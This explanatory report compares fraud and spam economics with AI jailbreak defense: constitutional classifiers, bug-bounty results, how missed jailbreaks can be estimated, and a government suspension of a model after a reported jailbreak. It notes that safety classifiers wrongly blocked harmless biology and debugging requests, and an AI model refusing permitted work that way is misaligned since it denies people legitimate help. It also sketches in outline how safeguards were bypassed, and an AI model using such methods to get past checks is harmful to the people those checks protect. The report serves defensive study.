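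Users sometimes disagree about whether a message is spam because their preferences differ. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studied such messages and found that even the best possible filter will do badly on them unless it takes each user's preferences into account. Some users also file dishonest reports, so Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor proposed a system that relies on users whose past reports have proved trustworthy, which gives malicious users less influence.

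A provider can also survey users instead of waiting for them to complain. The patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes asking chosen users about some of their incoming mail, including messages the filter would otherwise have removed. The provider can use their answers to find both spam the filter missed and legitimate mail it wrongly flagged.

### Why Google could not count invalid clicks

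Advertisers have a harder time recognizing fraud than cardholders do, because a click that never leads to a sale may have come from a bot or from a person who decided not to buy. In February 2005 a gift shop called Lane's Gifts and a firm called Caulfield Investigations sued Google and other companies for charging for clicks that did not come from customers. *Gift Shop Takes Google For $90M* (Boulton, 2006) reported that Google was close to settling for $90 million by March 2006. Lawyers from California argued that this would cover only 0.5% of the damages. A court document quoted in Cutts's *Independent report on invalid clicks released* calls that claim absurd because it would put the damages at $18 billion.

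Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, examined Google's defenses for the case in 2006. Tuzhilin, in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, describes how Google removed invalid clicks in several stages:

- Google first discarded test clicks by its own staff and records too garbled to read.
- A set of mostly simple filters then checked every click soon after it happened. One of them discarded the second click when someone double-clicked on an advertisement.
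- Automated alerts looked for more complicated patterns over longer periods.
- Investigators followed up on the alerts and on advertisers' complaints.

Google did not charge for clicks that the filters removed, and it credited advertisers for any invalid clicks it found after billing them. If investigators couldn't decide whether clicks were valid, the advertiser got the credit. When Google expelled a publisher, it credited advertisers for every click on that publisher's site over a certain period, valid or not. The credits therefore could not be used to count invalid clicks.

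No one could supply such a count, because whether a click is valid often depends on what the person intended. Someone who clicks an advertisement again after ten seconds may be comparing prices or trying to waste the advertiser's money, and the two clicks look identical in Google's records. Even whether to charge for both clicks of a double-click was a policy choice. Google charged for the second click until March 2005, and its revenue fell noticeably when it stopped.

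A click that leads to a purchase is almost certainly genuine, so sales data could have settled some cases. But many advertisers did not share their sales data with Google, and most sales happened too long after the click for the filters to use them. Advertisers could not see what else a visitor had searched for or clicked on. Tuzhilin called the published figures "guesstimates at best" and concluded that the true rate was impossible to measure.

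He still thought that Google could classify a sample of clicks and estimate its filters' error rates from that. Google's engineers told him that an unbiased sample would be extremely difficult to obtain. They offered six pieces of indirect evidence instead:

| Google's evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| New filters caught little that existing filters had missed | All the filters may miss the same clicks |
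| Later checks found few invalid clicks compared with the filters | The later checks may be poor |
| Complaints rose sharply after late 2004, but refunds did not | Google may have become stricter about refunds, or advertisers more suspicious |
| Refunds after complaints were tiny compared with the revenue given up through filtering | Advertisers can't complain about fraud they don't notice |
| Checks on random samples found cheating publishers at about the usual rate | The same investigators may miss the same tricks |
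| Advertising on partner sites led to almost as many sales per dollar as advertising on Google's own site | Fraud on Google's own site would lower the standard of comparison |

The sales comparison is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on Google recognising invalid clicks. Bots rarely buy anything, so a large amount of undetected fraud on partner sites should have reduced sales per dollar there. Tuzhilin judged Google's efforts to be reasonable, but wrote that the evidence would not satisfy him as a scientist.

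### Why jailbreaks are even harder to count

Jailbreaks rarely produce a complaint, because the user is the attacker and even a victim who suspected a model was involved would not know which developer to tell.

Stolen access is a partial exception, because the customer it was stolen from could notice the bill. Developers issue API keys that let customers' software use a model, and they bill customers for that use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

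Jailbreaks also share the problem of intent that Tuzhilin found with clicks. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic understood that the reason was a possible jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that defenders use this ability every day. Someone counting jailbreaks would have to decide whether each such request was an attack or ordinary maintenance.

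Laboratory tests measure how often an attack succeeds when someone tries it, but not how many attacks people try. A classifier that misses 1% of attempts lets through ten jailbreaks a month if attackers make 1,000 attempts, and 10,000 if they make a million. Real attackers may also prefer techniques that the testers never tried.

Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the same statement. This suggests that universal jailbreaks were hard to find. Anthropic also said it had received no reports of a worrying narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is weaker evidence that attackers had no narrow jailbreaks, because a criminal with a working one has good reason to keep it secret.

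Developers can search stored conversations for attacks they missed. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to research jailbreaks, so if it discovers a new technique, it can search the past month for earlier uses. It says this requirement has caused real difficulties with customers. But 30 days is short compared with the 120 days that cardholders usually have to dispute a payment. If a company finds out about a break-in two months later, the conversation that led to it may already have been deleted.

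### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on misuse they have discovered. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. The group's software monitored whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuilt the malware until those products no longer did.

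Published cases of misuse show what attackers can do with a model, but not how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight case studies, from romance scams to covert influence operations. A company could publish the same number of cases whether it had caught almost every attacker or very few.

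Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Fable or its Mythos models, in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model. All the other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Strong safeguards would explain this, and Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Attacks that Anthropic failed to detect would also explain it.

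Other disclosures give larger numbers, but they don't count jailbreaks either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, which includes bans for any policy breach, even using Claude from an unsupported country. In another report, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it knew enough about their techniques. A rise in bans can also result from either more misuse or better detection.

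Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different steps. One developer might see only a harmless-looking translation, while another company's model wrote the malware.

Outside evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the developer's own detectors. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public information among the ways Anthropic learns of misuse, alongside its detection tools and enforcement team. Material recovered from attackers, such as the chat logs that Cisco Talos analysed, can also provide this evidence. A developer could match the prompts in such logs to its own accounts and calculate what share of them it had already banned. That share would probably overstate the developer's success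 at catching attackers, since the careless attackers in such logs are likely to be easier to catch.

### Estimating the misses

A developer could have people review a random sample of conversations, but jailbreaks may be too rare for this to work well. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a successful jailbreak. Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding none, even though a service with 100 million conversations a month would have 1,000 jailbreaks. Reviewers could read a larger share of the suspicious conversations and a smaller share of the others, then adjust the estimate for the different sampling rates. But if they read one in 100,000 of the ordinary-looking conversations, each jailbreak they found there would add 100,000 to the estimate.

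A developer can also estimate how many attacks it missed by planting some of its own. Suppose it secretly runs 200 test jailbreaks on its live service and its monitoring team finds 150 of them, or 75%. If the team also finds 300 real jailbreaks in the same period, the true number would be about 400. This estimate works only if the real attacks are as easy to find as the planted ones. Google had a system for simulating attacks in 2006, and Tuzhilin covered it in his review.

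Capture-recapture, a method first developed for counting wildlife, uses the overlap between two searches. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a classifier finds 60 jailbreaks, investigators working independently from outside tips find 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The classifier found half of the investigators' cases. If it also finds half of all jailbreaks, its 60 cases imply a total of

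*N* = (60 × 40) ÷ 20 = 120

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different cases, so both searches missed about 40 of the estimated 120 jailbreaks. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total between about 90 and 145.

The calculation assumes that every jailbreak could have turned up in either search, and that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Suppose another 100 jailbreaks use a disguise that neither the classifier nor the investigators can recognise. These don't change the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate stays at 120 when the true total is 220. The estimate is also too low if the same careless attackers tend to appear on both lists. With 30 cases in common instead of 20, the formula gives a total of 80 and only ten misses.

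Two detectors that specialise in different attacks catch fewer of the same attacks than independent detectors would, which can lead to an overestimate of how many got through. With jailbreaks, an underestimate seems more likely, because adaptive attackers look for methods that get past every detector.

A large overlap between filters can be misleading. At Google, existing filters had already caught 97% to 98% of the clicks that one new filter could identify. This would mean that the existing filters caught nearly all invalid clicks if the filters were independent, but Google's engineers usually designed new filters by studying attacks they had already discovered by other means. A type of fraud that nobody at Google had noticed would probably have escaped the new filter too.

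*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to real attacks. It compared two major lists of phishing sites over 80 days, grouping sites that behaved alike into scams. It estimated that the lists covered about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of internet addresses the scammers used. The result depended heavily on what the researchers counted. Similarly, an AI developer could know most of the jailbreak techniques in use and still miss most of the accounts that use them.

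## Deciding how many attacks to tolerate and who pays for them

A defender can always catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so it has to decide how suspicious a payment or request must look before blocking it makes sense. The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *B* be the cost of blocking something legitimate, *L* the loss from a miss, and *p* the probability that a particular payment or request is an attack. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average, because the block is a mistake only if the request was legitimate. Letting it through costs *pL* on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

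*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose that declining a genuine card payment costs a bank $10 in phone calls and lost business, whatever the amount, and that a missed fraud costs it the whole payment. The bank should decline a $40 payment if the probability of fraud is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. For a $990 payment the threshold is 1%. The bank would knowingly approve a $40 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, because declining ten such payments would save $40 on the fraudulent one and cost $90 on the other nine.

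The same rule leads to a very different threshold when *L* is enormous. Suppose wrongly blocking a biology question costs the user $1 worth of time, while answering a question from someone building a biological weapon adds $100 million to the expected harm. The threshold is then about one in 100 million. If one biology question in a million came from such a person, the average question's risk would be 100 times the threshold. The developer would have to block every biology question except those it could show to be far safer than average.

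Anthropic did roughly this with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. It sent the blocked questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so users still got an answer. This made *B* smaller, which justifies blocking even more.

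In a small unofficial test on the website seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier was generally more likely to block high-school biology than virology.

In August Anthropic reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless questions in detail, such as those about lab results or symptoms, so that the classifier could recognise them as much safer than the average biology question. It had not decided that missing a weapon-builder mattered less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because a vaccine researcher and a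 weapon-builder may ask the same things.

### When attacks are rare

If attacks are rare enough, most of what even an accurate filter blocks is legitimate. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks and blocks 0.4% of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it catches nine or ten of the 10 attacks. It also blocks about 4,000 legitimate requests, so only about one in 420 blocked requests is an attack.

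The classifier is still worth running if stopping one attack does more good than about 420 wrongful blocks do harm. If each wrongful block costs $1, that means attacks that do more than about $420 of damage, which would include most ransomware but not most spam. But the developer could not reasonably ban every user whose request the classifier blocked, since almost all of them would be innocent.

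Catching the last 5% of attacks would barely change the ratio of wrongful blocks to attacks caught. Cutting the wrongful block rate from 0.4% to 0.05% would reduce wrongful blocks to about 500 per million requests, or 53 for each attack caught. When attacks are rare, a lower false positive rate can therefore matter more to a defender than a higher catch rate.

### Fraud limits in European payment law

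European payment law states in numbers how much fraud a payment company may tolerate. Online payments in the European Union normally require strong customer authentication, in which customers prove who they are in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The extra step stops fraud, but it also loses sales when customers mistype the code or give up. A provider may therefore skip it for payments that its own analysis rates as low-risk, as long as its fraud rate stays within a limit. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets the limits, given here in basis points:

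| Size of payment | Limit for cards | Limit for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Up to €250 | 6 | 1 |
| Up to €500 | 1 | 0.5 |

A provider may skip authentication on card payments of up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than €13 of every €10,000 in its online card payments. It has to count fraud even when it later recovers the money. If its fraud rate stays above the limit for a given payment size for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for payments of that size until the rate comes down.

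The limits are stricter for larger payments, which is consistent with the blocking rule when the loss from fraud grows but the cost of a wrongful block does not. They also give providers a commercial reason to catch fraud, because a provider with less fraud can offer customers a quicker checkout.

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to a December 2025 joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Large bank transfers between companies pull this average down. The rate for cards was 0.031% in the first half of 2023, according to the two bodies' 2024 report.

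### How rules on losses change the effort made

A defender following the blocking rule uses its own costs. If someone else pays for the attacks it misses, its *L* is smaller than the *L* for society as a whole, so it will let more attacks through.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) compares how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could generally leave the customer to prove that the bank was at fault. American banks therefore paid for more of the fraud, but Anderson reported that they spent less on security than European banks and still suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. British banks had grown careless about complaints, which are one of the best sources of information on missed attacks.

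Card payments have detailed rules on who bears the loss from fraud. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the card networks usually waive even that. The issuing bank normally bears the loss on a purchase in a shop, while the merchant bears it on an online purchase, through a chargeback. An online merchant can usually pass the loss back to the issuing bank by having the bank authenticate the customer, and the networks similarly shifted losses to get shops to accept chip cards. Each of these rules puts the loss on a party that can help prevent fraud. The merchant knows what the customer ordered and where to send it, and the bank knows how the customer usually spends.

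The rules work less well against scams in which the customer makes the payment. A victim who believes a caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department may pass every authentication check and send the money willingly. The European authorities' December 2025 report found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mostly because of such scams.

Britain changed this on 7 October 2024, when it began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most individuals who fall for such a scam, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud, and they can deduct up to £100 from a claim. These exceptions address the worry that people will take less care if they expect a refund.

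Charging the receiving firm was the larger change. Scammers need accounts to receive the money, and the firms that opened those accounts used to have little to lose from them. If a victim sends £10,000 to such an account, the firm that opened it now owes £5,000, so it has a reason to check new customers and freeze suspicious payments.

It is hard to tell how much fraud the rule has prevented. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, counted 8% fewer scams of this kind in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%, to £257.5 million. Banks may have stopped many small scams while criminals concentrated on larger ones, such as fake investments. The figures also don't measure what would have happened without the rule.

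### What it costs to block jailbreaks

The best public figures on the cost of blocking jailbreaks come from two papers by Anthropic researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of what a model may and may not discuss, which they called a constitution. They had a model generate thousands of harmful and harmless examples from this list, then trained one classifier on requests and another on replies. The reply classifier scores each reply as the model writes it, so it can stop the reply partway through.

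To test a prototype, researchers invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak. They estimated that 183 took an active part and spent over 3,000 hours in total. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would have given.

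But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, focused on chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

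Those numbers resemble the earlier example of a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and blocks 0.4% of legitimate requests, but they are less certain than they look. The increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The human testers had also attacked the prototype, not the practical version. Participants in a later bug bounty found one universal jailbreak in the system, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

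Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the defense much cheaper in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request, which caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run. They then added a cheaper classifier that checks everything first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive one. The cheaper classifier can raise many false alarms, much as a bank's automated alerts can when an investigator checks them before blocking a card.

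In the final system, the first check was a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computed while writing its answer, so it added almost no compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

| System | Computing cost, with the first generation at 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
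| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their rebuilt version of the first generation had a rate of only 0.073%. The reduction in computing is therefore much clearer than the reduction in wrongful blocks. The final system ran on live traffic in December 2025 without being allowed to block anything, so the test could not show how users would react to being blocked.

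Testers found too few serious jailbreaks to rank the systems with confidence. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight weapons questions. Testers found one in about 1,736 hours on the final system. In a test of that length, they would have found one or none about half the time if the system were as easy to break as the previous version, and about one time in eight if it were as easy to break as the first generation.

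None of the paid testers found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at that level of detail for either of the last two systems. Experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the version that runs the cheap classifier first, but the system made this hard enough that they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 became the main test of how many jailbreaks a government would tolerate. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations.

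Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model by setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups. It meant to block all help with things like ransomware, and with work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems. Both have obvious uses for attackers. It allowed some lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools could already find, but blocked a large fraction of it as a precaution. It did not mean to block ordinary debugging, but the classifiers blocked some of that too because the margin was so wide.

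The margin affected a noticeable minority of users. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model, so up to one in 20 did. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company said it expected to block some harmless requests at first. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

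Two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* said that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly shared the findings with Anthropic first. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

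On Friday 12 June, after hours of talks, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a government letter imposing export controls. The controls barred any foreign national from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

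#### How severe the jailbreak was

Officials described a serious breach. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported that Sacks still considered the issue easy to resolve.

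The public could not check some of the other claims. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan noted that it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

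Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, simple and previously known. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details in their first call. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

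Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government published no evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked anything more. Based on the public evidence, the reported outputs gave an attacker almost no new capability, so *L* in the blocking rule was close to zero.

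The government's concern makes more sense if it was about what the jailbreak might lead to. If researchers could get past the safeguards within two days, others might reach the abilities that no other model had. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" in dismissing the finding as isolated. How much the Amazon report supports that worry depends on how close its method came to the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic said the method had only reached into the safety margin, which exists so that small failures stay harmless.

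Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it was based on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He added that other government departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

#### What the repair cost

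After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

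The new classifier wrongly blocked more requests from programmers, though Anthropic has not said how many more. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the classifier made those users worse off to stop something they could have done with Haiku 4.5. But it also allowed users to get the model back after almost three weeks without it. Suspending a model blocks every legitimate request along with the attacks.

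Anthropic relaxed its restrictions in the next version. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that model may look for software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. Partly for this reason, the cybersecurity safeguards should interrupt users of the company's programming tool about 60% less often. Much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do in June was now permitted.

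A European payment company can look up how much fraud would make it lose its exemption. Anthropic had no such number, and neither did the officials who had to decide whether one jailbreak was too many. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. An administration official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Until someone sets a written limit, the government and developers would have to negotiate how much jailbreaking to tolerate case by case.

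### When one success is too many

Card issuers can tolerate a filter that misses 1% of attacks. If thieves make 500 attempts worth $100 each, about five succeed, and the issuer can recover the $500 loss through fees.

Suppose a single success could cause a catastrophe. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). To bring that down to 1%, the safeguard would have to block about 99.998% of attempts, or all but one in 50,000. No published test comes close to showing that a safeguard can do this against people trying to beat it.

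Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If the safeguard fails on 1% of methods and always stops the rest, an attacker who repeats one of the blocked methods 500 times will fail every time. But an attacker who adapts may succeed much sooner than calculated.

One answer is also rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker needs help with many consecutive steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, a figure based on their most successful tester. An attacker who needed ten detailed answers would get all of them only 0.6% of the time. That is reassuring if the attacker gets one try at each step and cannot tell a bad answer from a good one. With unlimited retries, the attacker would soon have all ten. A universal jailbreak would also remove most of the protection,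 because the method that worked on the first step would probably work on the others.

The comparison with card fraud therefore holds for jailbreaks that lead to theft or spam, where a developer can reasonably aim for a low rate of loss, but not for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For those weapons, the developer has to limit how many attempts anyone can make as well as how often attempts succeed. With the same 99% of attempts blocked, stopping an attacker after 20 attempts reduces their chance of success from 99% to 18%.

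### Who pays for a missed jailbreak

A missed card fraud costs a bank or merchant money, but the loss from a missed jailbreak usually falls on the victim. The developer may lose some of its reputation or, as Anthropic found, its permission to offer the product, but neither loss depends much on how badly the victim suffered.

Developers also bear only part of the loss from wrongful blocks. They lose some customers, but users lose time and sometimes money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has answered, though it does not charge for those that its cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage. A developer that considers only its own losses could therefore block too little or too much. Anthropic blocks almost all biology questions, which shows that a company can be very cautious without being liable for the harm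 from attacks, but nothing obliges its competitors to do the same.

Making developers pay for misses would raise their *L*. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, described a draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would clearly help a company whose systems a model broke into by mistake, but it might not help the victim of a jailbreak, because the model would be doing what its user intended. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective design, much as they can sue the makers of other products. A victim could then argue that a safer design would have withstood the jailbreak.

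Courts would have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard. American judges have often compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. This test is similar to the blocking rule. A developer would struggle to argue that a classifier adding less than 1% to its computing costs was too expensive. It could argue more convincingly that a stricter classifier would have blocked too many legitimate users.

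Liability would work less well for jailbreaks than for card fraud, for two reasons. First, a cardholder's bank knows which merchant took the payment, but a hacked company would have to find out which model the attacker had used. If only one victim in ten could do so, the developer would expect to pay for a tenth of the harm. Second, the largest harms would exceed what any company could pay. A developer worth $100 billion could pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion claim, so it would take too much risk with biological weapons even if liability were perfectly enforced. A government that wants less risk has to set the limit in advance, as European law does for payment fraud.

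## Raising the price of a working attack

Computer scientists proposed fighting spam with a kind of postage more than a decade before Bill Gates did. Postage raises *c* in the profit formula, so it could work even against a spammer whose messages get past every filter.

### Postage paid in computing time

Few people wanted to collect money for email. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders' computers instead use processing time to solve a puzzle for each message. Engineers call this proof of work.

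The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number into a text, and runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. The text counts as a stamp only if the resulting string starts with enough zeros. Nobody can predict which trial number will work, so the computer keeps trying new ones. A stamp that needs 20 binary zeros takes about a million tries on average. The recipient's computer checks the stamp with a single calculation, and the sender can't reuse it for someone else because it contains the recipient's address.

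The puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for everyone else. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton looked for a difficulty that met both conditions. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which would need an exemption.

The first case is a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection bring this to about $1. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per message, so each machine had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover its costs. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would limit the machine to 20,000 a day, leaving no profit.

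But postage would also drive out competitors, and the remaining spammers could then raise their prices. The best estimates at the time suggested that about three recipients in 100,000 bought something, so a seller who made $57 on each order of fake medicine could afford to pay 0.1 cents per message. At that price, a spammer could cover costs and earn a modest wage by sending only 2,000 messages per machine per day, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds per message.

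Two thousand messages is 33 times what the average honest computer sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, while other people would use whatever they had. Even the best puzzle designs ran four times faster on some computers than on others, which cut the margin from 33 times to about eight times.

Laurie and Clayton then considered stolen computers, which they thought more realistic. One virus had reportedly infected a million machines in January 2004. If a million such machines sent all the world's spam, each would send 47,000 messages a day. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require a puzzle that took almost six minutes per message, which would limit each machine to 250 messages a day. That is only about four times what the average legitimate user's computer sent.

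Many honest senders send far more mail than average. In one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% had sent more than 250 messages. Hijacked computers can solve puzzles all day and night, but many people switch on their computers shortly before they write, which leaves little time to solve puzzles in advance. A limit of 250 messages a day allows about 11 an hour, and Laurie and Clayton found that 13% of customers exceeded that hourly rate, so some of their mail would have been delayed.

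#### Who pays for the stamp

Like a charge in money, the puzzles would burden the owners of hijacked computers. Their machines would run slower and their electricity bills would rise, and they might never notice. The puzzle still limits *n*, the number of messages each machine can send, but the spammer can make up for this by hijacking more machines.

Later evidence suggests that this objection was stronger than the first. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign earned so little per email that, on computers costing $1 a day, a puzzle taking a third of a second per email would have used up all of the spammer's income. But Storm's owners used hijacked computers, so they would not have paid for the computing time.

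Others tried to spare honest senders by requiring proof of work only for some messages. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed demanding a puzzle only for messages that already looked like spam. Adam Back wrote in 2004 that he was using Hashcash to reduce false positives rather than requiring a stamp on every message. Both approaches use proof of work to support a spam filter, so they depend on the filter's accuracy.

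Customers of hosted AI models usually pay for each token their software uses, which works like charging postage on email. As with spam, attackers can shift the charge to someone else. When extortionists used a company's stolen API key for three weeks, the usage went on that company's account. Raising the price of every request would cost honest customers more and would not affect an attacker who uses someone else's key.

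### Pricing a jailbreak in expert time

Developers can also make jailbreaks more expensive to find. Honest users don't need to find jailbreaks, so stronger safeguards affect them only indirectly, mainly by wrongly blocking their requests, but the effect can still be noticeable. OpenAI said that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledged that they can interfere with harmless work.

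The simplest way to measure how much work a jailbreak takes is to time an expert finding one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get each system to answer questions about misusing biology. The first took ten minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

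The increase is less impressive in money. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, the price rose from about $17 to just over $700. Few people have the necessary skill, though, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. The comparison also rests on one test of each system. It shows that a developer can make jailbreaks much harder to find, but not that every developer has.

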